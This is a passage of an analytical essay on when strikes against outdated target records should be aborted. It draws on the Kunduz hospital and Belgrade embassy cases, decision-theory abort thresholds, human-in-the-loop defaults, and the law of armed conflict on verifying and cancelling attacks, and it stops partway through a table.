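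The surveillance aircraft's operators could add context for the strike cell only through a secure chat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Said recommended better information sharing, better checks for civilians and a procedure to counter confirmation bias. Part of the remedy was to have someone keep asking, "what else could it be?" It makes sense to give that job to someone who hasn't spent the day building the case against the driver.

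### A crew that asked questions and still fired

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130U gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The crew had watched it for 68 minutes before firing 211 rounds over half an hour. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) counts 30 dead, while MSF counts 42, including 14 of its staff (Doctors Without Borders, 2016).

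The intended target was a government compound about 400 m away that Afghan special forces planned to clear of Taliban fighters. The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing. On the way, its equipment failed and it could no longer send video or electronic messages. The crew then believed that a missile had targeted them and moved to an orbit about eight miles away, according to a US statement held by the Eerste Kamer (2015), the Dutch senate. The aircraft's sensors were less accurate from there, and the correct coordinates, radioed by a controller on the ground, led the crew to an empty field.

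The crew noticed this, and a good deal more:

| What the crew noticed | What the crew did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinates led to a field, with a large compound 300 m away | Asked whether that compound was the target | The controller said yes 15 seconds later |
| Nine people were walking around, with no visible weapons | Reported nine men, but not the lack of weapons | The controller called them hostile because the Taliban held the compound |
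| From overhead, the same coordinates led to a different compound | Asked for a description of the target | The controller described a walled compound with an arched gate on the north side |
| An order to "soften the target" was vague | Asked what it meant | The controller said to destroy anything that might impede the Afghan forces |
| The order to attack didn't make clear which building to hit | Asked whether it was the T-shaped one | The controller said yes and cleared the crew to fire |

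People on the aircraft noticed the mismatch, questioned it and waited for answers, much as advocates of crews would expect. But neither the controller nor his commander could see the compound, and both relied on descriptions from Afghan officers who had the other compound in mind. The crew didn't pass on the coordinates of the compound they were watching until seconds before they fired. Without those coordinates, the answer "yes" established only that both sides were thinking of a large compound.

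The crew seems to have settled on the hospital because it had a gate on the north side. A crew member later wrote that the other compound didn't, so they knew "with 100% certainty" that they had the right place. They were wrong, because the description was mistaken and the coordinates were correct. The crew had some reason to distrust the coordinates, which had led to a field, but the coordinates now contradicted the description.

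A rough calculation shows how little certainty this justified. Suppose both compounds were initially equally likely, coordinates identify the wrong compound 2% of the time, and a description relayed by radio puts the gate on the wrong side 10% of the time. If the hospital was the target, the coordinates were wrong and the description was right, with probability 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. If the other compound was the target, the coordinates were right and the description was wrong, with probability 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098. The probability that the hospital was the target is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. Even a crew that trusted the coordinates and the description equally should have put it at 50%.

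The chain of command pushed toward a strike. The ground commander's troops had been fighting for almost four days with little rest. He heard gunfire and assumed that it had pinned down the Afghan convoy, and an Afghan officer passed on a request to "strike now". The convoy was in fact about 9 km from its objective. On the aircraft, one crew member complained that the controller was "being very vague", but the navigator reminded a colleague that the controller had already confirmed the compound as hostile. Once the order to attack arrived, the crew asked about the rules of engagement, which building to hit and which ammunition to use, but they didn't ask again whether this was the right compound.

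Even a direct question about the hospital did not correct the mistaken label. One headquarters knew of the hospital but thought the gunship was firing at something further north. During the attack, it asked the crew whether they were hitting the trauma centre, and they said no because they believed they were hitting a Taliban compound. MSF had begun calling at 2:19, eleven minutes after the first round, and commanders took almost 20 minutes to realise what was happening.

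The hospital had been on CENTCOM's no-strike list for almost a year. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that the crew never compared the compound's position with the list, and CENTCOM (2016) announced afterwards that aircraft would carry the list. A computer could have compared the two sets of coordinates at any point in the 68 minutes, since doing so requires no eyesight or moral judgement.

### Trust in people and trust in machines

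Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when better evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Hurley warns against this over-reliance, especially among operators who don't know how uncertain a system's results are.

Kunduz is a poor example of automation bias, because the crew rejected what the aircraft's system showed them and believed what they were told over the radio. If they had trusted the plotted coordinates once they were overhead, they would not have fired on the hospital. The preparations for the Minab strike fit the definition better, if Centcom staff did take the lack of a warning from Maven as reassurance.

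A rule such as "trust the instruments less" would therefore have helped in one case and done harm in the other. Both groups needed to know where a piece of information came from and whether anyone had checked it independently. At Kunduz, the description reached the crew through an Afghan officer, the ground commander and the controller, none of whom had checked it against the compound the crew was watching.

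These cases can't show how strong such biases are, because each has only one outcome. Researchers could show every crew the same video, tell half of them that the building is hostile and the other half nothing, and count how many in each group call off the attack. The difference would show how much the label affected the decision. In a second experiment, they could give the label to some crews by radio and to others through software, to see which crews find harder to doubt.

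### Crews that never see the target

A crew can see only what its aircraft and orders allow. A pilot who releases a coordinate-guided bomb from high altitude may have only the coordinates to check, as a missile's launch crew does, and may see nothing of the target except perhaps an explosion.

The clearest example is the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which NATO aircraft bombed shortly before midnight on 7 May 1999, when about 50 people were inside. The ICTY committee found that nobody realised at any stage that the bombs were aimed at an embassy. The CIA's mistake was already in the target record, and the presence of aircrews did not prevent the strike.

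The need to protect a crew can even reduce what it sees. NATO's pilots stayed at or above 15,000 feet for part of the Kosovo campaign for their own safety, and the Kunduz crew lost accuracy when they moved away from a suspected missile. Hurley points out that pilots take a long time to train and are hard to replace, so commanders hesitate to expose them to danger. He thinks uncrewed aircraft could take more of the risk. An expendable drone could fly low over a doubtful building and send back pictures, although the people watching could still make the same mistakes as the team in Kabul.

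Cameras partly make up for distance. With a one-degree view, the illustrative camera from the earlier section would show as much detail from 10 km as the missile's wider view did from 1 km. If a crew has such a camera and permission to wait, its main advantage over the missile is time. The missile had four seconds left at 1 km, but an aircraft can circle for as long as fuel and air defences allow. The ICTY committee thought that modern technology had allowed NATO to distinguish military from civilian targets in "the vast majority of cases", despite the altitude.

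### Would a crew have spared the school in Minab?

A crewed aircraft attacking from a distance with coordinates from the same target record would probably have hit the school, though this is a judgement that no evidence can settle. The crew would have had a position, an order and a description of a military building beside a real naval base. With more than 1,000 targets that day, there would have been no reason to look more closely at this one.

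A crew with orders to watch the building before attacking would have had a fair chance of noticing the change. The strike came in daylight, unlike the one in Kunduz, and the sports field, coloured walls and separate entrances were visible from above. Even without a camera, a pilot directly overhead at 15,000 feet could have made out a field 20 m long, though from 20 km away it would have looked only about three times as long as the smallest detail the eye can distinguish. Any children in the yard would have been the strongest sign.

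The crew would then have had to believe what they saw, even though they expected a barracks. If they had asked by radio, someone might have consulted the same outdated record and confidently confirmed the target, leaving them in the same position as the Kunduz crew. Asking would have helped only if the person who answered checked a recent image or a public map.

Suppose, as a guess, that in an attack of this kind a crew looks closely at the building 20% of the time, recognises a school in half of those cases, and then stops the attack 80% of the time. The school survives in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8%, of such attacks. If orders require every crew to look, the figure rises to 40%. On these guesses, the order to look saves more schools than having a crew without that order, and someone watching through a drone's camera could also carry it out.

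A call from the ground, as in the Libyan mission, could also have turned back a crewed aircraft if someone had discovered the school before it released its weapons. But the analyst's remark had been in a Pentagon system since 2019, and it's hard to see why a few more hours would have brought it to a commander's attention.

### The attacks that nobody counts

To compare crews with machines, one would want to know how often each stops an attack when the target record is false or civilians have arrived. For crews, that rate is

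attacks they stopped / (attacks they stopped + attacks that went ahead).

Both numbers should include only attacks that ought to have been stopped. Counting each incident once, the cases here include one attack that was stopped in time, over Libya, and five that were not: Grdelica, Djakovica, the Chinese embassy, Kunduz and Kabul. That gives a rate of 1 in 6, or 17%, but this figure is almost meaningless because the public record may omit attacks that crews called off. If crews had rightly called off another 95 attacks without any public report, the true rate would be 96 in 101, or about 95%.

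Attacks that kill civilians sometimes lead to inquiries with transcripts and hundreds of pages, but an attack that a crew calls off leaves no wreckage and usually no reason to investigate. The Libyan mission became public because a spokesman mentioned it as proof of British care. Even the review recommended to the US command in Afghanistan after Kunduz would cover every strike against a building but not those that crews called off.

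False aborts are just as hard to count. The Ministry of Defence has published no evidence that the civilians in Libya were where they were reported to be, so even the one success described here is unconfirmed. To get a reliable rate, an air force could ask crews at each debriefing whether they had considered aborting and what they had seen or been unsure about. Analysts would then have to compare the answers with later images of the targets, including those the crews did not attack.

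## How to weigh a missed change against a false abort

Even if air forces counted both kinds of mistake, they would still have to decide how many false aborts to accept to prevent one missed change. A weapon that aborted at the slightest doubt would hit almost no schools, but it would also fail to attack most barracks. Decision theory has a simple rule for choosing how much doubt should stop an attack.

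### The abort threshold

Let *p* be the chance that the target record no longer holds, *L* the loss from a missed change and *B* the loss from a false abort. Continuing is a mistake only if the record is false, so its expected loss is *pL*. Aborting is a mistake only if the record is true, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*. Aborting is the better choice when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

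*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If they are equal, the attack should stop when *p* exceeds 50%. If a missed change is 20 times as bad as a false abort, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, and if it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same formula to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal order of allocation.

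The rule is closely related to one for classifiers that can decline to answer. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, refusals and correct readings in machines that read printed characters. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the rule he published in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for a refusal, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, that probability must be above 80%.

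Aborting is like refusing to answer, except that every refusal by Chow's machine carries a penalty *c*, whereas an abort carries the penalty *B* only when the record was true. If every abort carried the penalty *B*, the threshold would be *B*/*L*, which is 5% instead of 4.8% in the example. The two thresholds are close whenever *L* is much larger than *B*.

### A thousand targets

Suppose 1,000 targets have seven-year-old records, and 6.8% of those records are stale, as in the earlier model of how records age. A detector raises an alarm for 70% of the changed targets and a false alarm for 5% of the unchanged ones. These figures are illustrative, as is the assumption that *L* is 20 times *B*.

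| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record stale | 47.6 | 20.4 | 68 |
| Record still true | 46.6 | 885.4 | 932 |
| Chance that the record is stale | 50.5% | 2.25% | 6.8% |

Before any check, the chance that the record is stale is 6.8%, above the 4.8% threshold, so the attack is unjustified. If the detector raises no alarm, the chance falls below the threshold and the attack can go ahead. If it raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 50% and the weapon should abort, even though almost half of the alarms are false.

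A coordinate-guided weapon has no detector, so planners can apply the rule only before launch. With these figures, they shouldn't launch until someone has checked the target. If 1% of such sites change their function each year, the chance that a record is out of date crosses the threshold about five years after its last check.

Weapons that follow the rule would still strike about 20 changed targets out of the 1,000, because the detector doesn't flag them and nothing else distinguishes them from the 885 valid ones.

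Silence from the detector also tells us nothing if the detector can't pick up the kind of change that matters. In this example, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, so it cuts the odds of a stale record to roughly a third of their previous value. If the detector raised an alarm for only 5% of changed targets, the same rate as for unchanged ones, silence would not change the odds.

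An average detection rate can hide this problem. Suppose that 51 of the 68 changed targets are abandoned or demolished, while the other 17 have become schools, clinics or homes. The detector raises an alarm at 90% of the abandoned or demolished ones but only 10% of those in civilian use. It still detects 70% of the changed targets overall, but 15 of the 20 it misses are in civilian use. When the detector raises no alarm, the chance that a target is in civilian use is 1.7%, the same as before the check.

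The losses also differ between kinds of change. Suppose the loss is almost zero for striking an empty site and 80*B* for striking one in civilian use. The average loss from a missed change is still 20*B*. But when the detector reports no change, continuing has an expected loss of 1.35*B*, compared with 0.98*B* for aborting. The weapon should therefore abort, although the rule allowed the attack when calculated with averages. Anyone who applies the rule needs separate detection rates and losses for each kind of change, at least for those that put civilians in the building.

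### When another look is worth the delay

Doctors face a similar choice among treating a patient, withholding treatment and ordering a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, calculate two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test only when the probability falls between them.

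In an attack, a look at the target could change the decision only if the chance that the record is stale, as estimated before the look, lies between two thresholds. With the same detector and the same ratio of losses, and if looking causes no loss of its own, the thresholds are about 0.4% and 14%. At 15%, for example, the chance would still be 5.3% if the detector gave no alarm, so the attack should stop whatever the detector shows.

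At 6.8%, calling off all 1,000 attacks would have an expected loss of 932*B*, while following the detector would have one of 455*B*. Each look therefore saves about 0.48*B* on average, and is worth taking if the delay, fuel and danger add up to a smaller loss. For a fixed building, delay usually does little harm because the building will still be there tomorrow. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* argues that commanders need more certainty when they have days or weeks to decide, several opportunities to strike and no threat to their own forces.

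A mobile missile launcher may drive away during the look. If somebody identified it a few minutes ago with a 2% chance of error, and *L* is still 20*B*, attacking at once has an expected loss of 0.4*B*. Checking first reduces this to 0.17*B* if the launcher stays but raises it to 0.98*B* if it leaves. Checking therefore has the lower expected loss only if the chance of losing the launcher is below about 28%. If the launcher has a 5% chance of leaving in any minute, the look can take up to about six and a half minutes, which is long enough to ask an operator but probably not to get a new satellite image.

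If the launcher is about to fire on a town, *B* is much larger. With *L* only twice *B*, the threshold rises to 33%. An alarm from this detector would raise the chance of a mistake from 2% to 22%, still below the threshold, so it couldn't justify an abort.

A late warning that a weapon's target has changed is as good a reason to abort as an early one, provided the weapon can still turn away safely, because the harm comes at impact. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025) considers a different case, in which a machine such as an aircraft develops a fault during a mission. An abort may then be pointless if returning to base takes longer than finishing the mission, because the machine can fail on the way back.

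### Continue by default, or stop by default

Planners also have to choose what happens when nobody intervenes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish a human "in the loop", who must authorise the attack before it proceeds, from a human "on the loop", who can abort an attack that would otherwise proceed.

The two arrangements lead to the same attacks if the operator always responds in time and in the same way under both. They differ when jamming cuts the link or the operator is too busy to answer. Suppose this happens in 200 of the 1,000 attacks. About 14 of those targets have changed and 186 haven't. If the weapon continues by default, it strikes the 14, for a loss of 272*B*, and if it stops by default, it spares the 186, for a loss of 186*B*.

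When no answer arrives, nobody has learned anything new about the target, so *p* doesn't change. The default should therefore be the action the rule gives without a check. That means stopping for the seven-year-old record and continuing for the launcher identified minutes ago, so a single default for every target would be wrong for many of them.

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (January 2023), requires a system to stop if it can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. It must then end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. This rule is useful when a weapon wanders or arrives late. It would help with a stale record only if somebody had made the record's description one of those limits.

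Onboard software also needs a default. It can continue unless it detects something wrong, or stop unless it finds positive evidence that the record is correct, such as military vehicles parked inside the gate. Suppose such evidence is visible at 40% of unchanged targets and 1% of changed ones. The table compares the resulting errors for the 1,000 targets and shows the expected loss in units of *B*.

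| Rule | Changed targets struck | Valid targets spared | Loss if *L* = 20*B* | Loss if *L* = 100*B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack everything | 68 | 0 | 1,360 | 6,800 |
| Attack nothing | 0 | 932 | 932 | 932 |
| Continue unless there is an alarm | 20 | 47 | 455 | 2,087 |
| Stop unless the target is confirmed | 0.7 | 559 | 573 | 627 |

Aborting unless the weapon confirms the target nearly eliminates missed changes, but it abandons most valid attacks. With these inputs, this rule is better when a missed change is more than 26 times as bad as a false abort. It also handles unforeseen changes better, because the software only has to recognise a working barracks, not everything a barracks could become. But the enemy can exploit the rule by hiding the vehicles.

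A third arrangement lets either a person or the machine veto the attack. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists the possible errors: a protected target is struck only if both fail to recognise it, but a valid target is spared if either makes a mistake. Adding an operator who catches half of the changes and wrongly stops 5% of valid attacks reduces the number of changed targets struck from 20 to 10 but raises false aborts from 47 to 91, assuming the operator's mistakes are independent of the detector's. If both rely on the same picture, or the operator has already read that the building is a barracks, both may well miss that it is a school.

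The operator's veto may also have little influence. Douer and Meyer calculate that an ideally rational operator's share in determining the outcome drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator at distinguishing targets from other objects. This assumes the machine is set to weigh errors as the operator does. Such an operator mostly follows the machine, which is the right choice if the machine is as sensitive as the operator believes.

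### Can anyone price lives against missions?

Choosing whether to attack implies a judgment about the ratio of *L* to *B*, even if nobody states it. In the example, a commander who attacks all 1,000 targets without a check is acting as though a missed change were less than 14 times as bad as a false abort. One who refuses to attack even when the detector reports no change is acting as though it were more than 43 times as bad. Many people will object that the ratio is meaningless because a child's life and a destroyed barracks have no common unit, and that is a serious objection to claiming a precise value.

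A machine can't work out the relative costs of a missed change and a false abort from the probability of a change alone. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes a test in which missing a student who is about to drop out costs 1,000, but no cost is given for an unnecessary intervention. The correct response is to report the probability, flag the missing cost and make no decision.

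*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) suggests that an autonomous system could derive the weights itself by running simulations with different levels of force protection and proportionality, and then decide whether to fire. Simulations can help predict the outcome of each choice, but they can't establish how bad killing a child is compared with leaving a garrison intact. Commanders should set that weight before launch, when someone else can question it.

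Some rules don't require anyone to state how much worse a missed change is than a false abort. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two: setting an acceptable error rate and answering as many cases as possible, or setting the share of cases to answer and making as few errors as possible. A commander using the first rule might require that no more than 1% of the targets attacked have changed. Attacking whenever the detector reports no change would break that limit, since 2.25% of the targets attacked would have changed. Attacking only confirmed targets would meet it, at about 0.2%. The second rule is much less suitable, because setting the share of attacks to carry out would keep them going however outdated the target list had become.

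Militaries already require a set level of certainty. US policy for strikes on terrorists away from active battlefields required "near certainty" that no civilians would be hurt, according to Just Security. If a commander aims to minimise loss, requiring 95% certainty that the record holds implies that *L* is 19 times *B*, and requiring 99% implies that it is 99 times *B*. When the detector stays silent, certainty is 97.75%, which meets the 95% standard but not the 99% one.

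Criminal courts make a similar trade-off. Under a formula in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + *D*g/*D*i), where *D*g is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and *D*i is the harm of convicting an innocent one. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad, the jury needs about 91% certainty. According to the notes, the formula doesn't assume utilitarianism, though it does assume that people can put numbers on the harms. A person can also treat the standard as a duty, without deriving it from harms.

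People may not know how much worse they consider a missed change than a false abort. *Decision Theory Reasonable Doubt and Utility Erroneous Acquittals* reports that asking jurors directly how certain they need to be to convict yields a quite different standard from asking them to value the four possible outcomes of a trial. Commanders could answer both kinds of question before a campaign. A commander who demanded 99% certainty that the target was unchanged, but rated a missed change only five times as bad as a false abort, which implies a standard of 83%, would need to reconsider one of the answers.

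### When a false abort also costs lives

A missile launcher that survives because of a false abort may kill people an hour later. The rule still applies, but this is a good reason to make *B* large. *B* should include the expected deaths, allowing for the chance that somebody else stops the launcher first. For a barracks that the attackers can strike tomorrow, *B* is usually only the harm from a day's delay.

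*Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) proposes a similar comparison for lawyers and commanders, in which an attack becomes lawful when the value of the desired effect times its probability exceeds the value of the unintended harm times its probability. The probability of the effect depends on whether the attackers have identified the target correctly, whether the weapon destroys it, and whether destroying it achieves anything. If the weapon is equally likely to destroy a barracks or a clinic, that probability cancels from both sides and leaves the abort rule, with *B* reduced when the attack would achieve little, such as when an insurgent leader's deputy would take over the same day.

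Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formula mechanically, since nobody can calculate these values exactly. They also discuss the legal scholar Adil Haque's stricter view that mistakenly killing an innocent person is worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill. On his view, *L* is larger than *B* even when the same number of lives is at stake, so the attack should stop at some chance of error below 50%. Haque thinks soldiers who see armed men need the most certainty when the men threaten nobody, and the least when the men seem about to attack a much larger number of people.

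Schmitt and Schauss prefer not to import this moral principle into the law. Their disagreement with Haque is about the ratio, and better sensors couldn't settle it. But with the illustrative detector, any ratio between about 1 and 43 means the weapon should abort after an alarm and otherwise continue. People who disagree about morality could therefore often agree on what a particular weapon should do.

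### When nobody knows the probabilities

The remaining objection is that *p* is a guess. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which can't be obtained in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also finds that errors in the probabilities make the rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* attributes some civilian deaths to people misunderstanding how certain the intelligence was.

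However, the decision depends only on whether *p* is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that when *c* is 0.2 in Chow's rule, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. In the 1,000-target example, following the detector is the right policy if between about 0.4% and 14% of the records are stale, so planners can use the rule even if they can't tell whether the share is 3% or 10%.

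Sometimes even a rough range for *p* is unavailable, because the software's estimate may be meaningless for an image unlike its training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes these unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. Another look may settle an ambiguous image, but the weapon needs a separate instruction for an unfamiliar one, such as to ask an operator or follow the default that planners chose before launch.

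The detection rate is the hardest input to obtain. With the other figures unchanged, the absence of an alert justifies an attack only if the detector catches more than about 35% of changes. No published test shows whether any weapon's detector reaches that rate for buildings that have changed from military to civilian use.

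## The legal duty to cancel an attack

The law of armed conflict limits which abort thresholds a commander can choose. It requires attackers to check a target before an attack, and to cancel the attack if they learn that the target is civilian. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They don't specify a probability at which an attack must be cancelled, and lawyers disagree about what the rules require of someone who uses a weapon that can't observe its target.

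### What the treaty requires

Article 57(2) contains two duties that matter when a target changes. Before an attack, those who plan or decide on it must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. From then until impact, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a legal summary from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, explains that the same article also covers warnings to civilians and the choice of weapons.

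Suppose again that a barracks has become a clinic. The planners break the first duty if they skipped a feasible check, even if they sincerely believed the record. The second duty doesn't arise until it becomes apparent that the building is a clinic. States usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including both humanitarian and military considerations. An hour-long check would be feasible for a fixed building that planners chose weeks ago, but perhaps not for a missile launcher about to fire.

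Article 52(3) requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a place normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, a house or a school, is not making an effective contribution to military action. This resembles the earlier rule of stopping unless the weapon confirms the target, but it applies only to places that are normally civilian. The building in Minab had been a school for about a decade, so it should have qualified easily. A barracks where families took shelter last week is a harder case, because lawyers could disagree about whether it is normally civilian.

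The presumption helps only once somebody has a doubt. A planner who sees only a tidy record labelled "barracks" has none. A mismatch with a public map, an alarm from a seeker, or a record that nobody has checked for seven years could raise one. The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, but if the slightest doubt counted, attackers could almost never strike a house that fighters had taken over.

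### Which states the rules bind

By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by the protocol, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States and Iran both signed the protocol in 1977, but neither has ratified it, so it did not bind either of them as a treaty when the missiles hit the school in Minab.

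Both countries still have to follow customary law, which is general practice that states accept as legally binding. According to the ICRC's casebook, the rules on conducting hostilities exist in both Protocol I and custom, and the customary rules also cover civil wars. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also treats the duty to verify a target as customary, citing a 2005 ICRC study. That study includes a customary duty to cancel as well, but its wording is softer than the treaty's. It requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack, which allows for a missile that nobody can recall.

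The presumption that doubtful places are civilian is less settled as customary law. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This brought US policy much closer to Article 52(3), although a planner who trusts a false record would still have information indicating a military objective.

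Other states outside the protocol also reserve their position on customary law. On 4 September 2026, at UN talks on autonomous weapons, Türkiye said it would accept a text containing several duties phrased as "must", but not as proof that those duties were settled customary law. According to a UN transcript, it explained that such duties apply to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations.

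### To whom must the error become apparent?

Article 57(2) specifies who must verify a target, but its clause on cancellation doesn't specify who must have noticed the error. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, this clause applies mainly to the people carrying out the attack. That reading works well for a pilot who is still looking at the target, but less well for a missile, because its launch crew may have no tasks left and no view of the target.

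In a large armed force, somebody may know about an error that the attackers have not noticed. An analyst had recorded the changes at Minab in 2019. If an error is apparent once anyone in the armed forces has the information, this one had been apparent for almost seven years, but if it has to be apparent to someone taking part in the attack, it may not have been before impact.

The first extreme would require commanders to cancel attacks because of remarks they had no way of finding, and the second would reward commanders who kept awkward information from the people launching the missiles. A more workable test would count what the people running the attack knew and any warning that had reached their headquarters or their own systems. At Kunduz, MSF was telephoning while the gunship fired on its hospital. Under this test, the error would have become apparent when the callers reached someone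 who could pass on an order to stop, even though the crew still believed it was firing at the Taliban.

The analyst's remark fits better under the duty to verify, because it existed long before the attack. The legal question is whether a feasible search would have found it. The remark was in a tool with no link to the targeting database, so a planner working alone might well have missed it. It is harder to argue that the Pentagon, which ran both systems, could not feasibly have connected them in seven years.

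Suppose a drone's program detects a playground that isn't in the target record, but nobody has programmed it to report the difference. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft, delegates at the UN talks provisionally agreed that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". On that basis, the program's output triggers no duty until it reaches a person. Designers could then avoid the duty to cancel by leaving out the alarm, which is a good reason to ask whether they should have included one.

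### A weapon that can't notice anything

On one reading of Article 57, a duty to cancel arises during a coordinate-guided missile's flight only if someone elsewhere discovers the error and can still communicate with the missile. The missile cannot observe its target, so it cannot make the error apparent, and the burden falls on checks before launch.

This fits the ICRC's view of autonomous weapons. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that an operator must fully verify the target before launching such a weapon. Sari takes the same view of any weapon sent against a specific target that a person has selected, such as a building. This approach leaves no doubt about who is responsible, because a person has to complete the check while it can still change the decision.

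A check goes out of date. Sari cites a 2021 SIPRI study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, who left open how long an assessment stays valid after an autonomous weapon is activated, and whether somebody must keep it current. Suppose an operator confirms that there are no civilians in an area, and the chance of some arriving is 2% in any hour. The chance that the check is out of date is about 0.7% for a missile that lands 20 minutes later, and 11.4% for a loitering munition that waits six hours. If missing a change is 20 times as bad as aborting needlessly, the threshold for aborting is 4.8%, so the check would expire after about two and a half hours.

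Sari disagrees with the ICRC about weapons that find their own targets. An operator might send a drone to search an area for enemy vehicles without knowing which vehicle it will attack. Sari divides verification into four parts:

- gathering information
- assessing how reliable it is
- deciding whether the target is lawful
- identifying the particular person or object to attack

The fourth part can't be complete until the drone has found something. At launch, the operator also can't finish weighing the harm to civilians, because this depends on knowing the target. Sari concludes that the duty continues after activation, with its parts divided between the operator and the machine.

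His argument makes a weapon's perception legally important, since part of the verification now happens on board. But it doesn't help much with the clinic, because the planners had finished identifying that building long before launch. The failure was in assessing whether the record was still reliable.

A last look at the target could fail in the same way. Sari writes that under NATO doctrine, operators must positively identify a planned target before engaging it. To do so, they must establish that the object in front of them is the validated target. A crew could correctly confirm that it had found the building on the list even if that building was a clinic.

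The opposing reading applies the duty of precaution to the choice of weapon. If a missile can neither observe its target nor receive an order to turn away, whoever chose it made cancellation impossible, and that choice may itself break the duty. The most obvious basis for this argument is the part of Article 57(2) that requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, but its stated aim is to limit incidental harm, meaning harm to civilians from an attack on a military target. If planners mistake a school for a barracks and a missile hits it, the school was the intended target, so the harm does not clearly fit that definition. A stronger argument might rest on Article 57(1), which requires "constant care" to spare civilians, or on the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, which might include sending a weapon that can observe it.

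Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also works on the law of armed conflict, comes close to this reading. It says attackers can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. The ICRC also supports part of this reading. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), so it doesn't think careful checks before launch make every weapon acceptable.

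Neither position makes every missile without a seeker unlawful. If analysts looked at a barracks yesterday and saw soldiers drilling in the yard, a coordinate-guided missile may be a careful choice, and its accuracy may spare people nearby. The second reading is most persuasive when the record is old, a weapon with a camera is available and the attack can wait. Even then, it may be unnecessary to object to the missile. Images from December 2025 showed people playing in the yard at Minab, so if nobody on the targeting staff looked at them, it is simpler to argue that failing to check was a breach than that choosing a Tomahawk was.

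### Limits on time and area

Under US policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to stop or ask its operator when it can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. Testing and training must provide enough confidence that it will keep to those limits. The January 2023 edition still seems to be in force, since Sari relies on it throughout a paper that cites web pages he consulted in August 2026.

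Suppose a commander permits a drone to attack one building, within 30 minutes and inside an area 2 km across. The commander's record describes the building as a barracks, but it is a clinic. The drone reaches the clinic, in the middle of the area, after 12 minutes. It has kept within every limit, so the limits don't make it abort. They can't reveal the error because the commander took the building's location from the same false record.

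A commander could add a description of the barracks to the limits, but the directive doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

The directive also covers lost communications. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon is on an uncrewed platform and loses its link, it must not select a new target by itself, which helps protect bystanders. But it may still attack the target the operator selected earlier, so a drone already heading for the clinic could continue.

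### What the UN negotiators agreed

Governments have discussed similar limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, called the rolling text, required users to comply with the existing rules on precautions in attack. Those rules include the duty to cancel, but the draft had no separate clause on cancelling.

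The text did say that states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. They should also ensure that people can deactivate it in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon with a self-destruct timer and no radio receiver would satisfy this second measure.

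| Measure in the December 2025 text | A barracks became a clinic three years ago | A family arrives during the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on duration | No effect | Makes this less likely |
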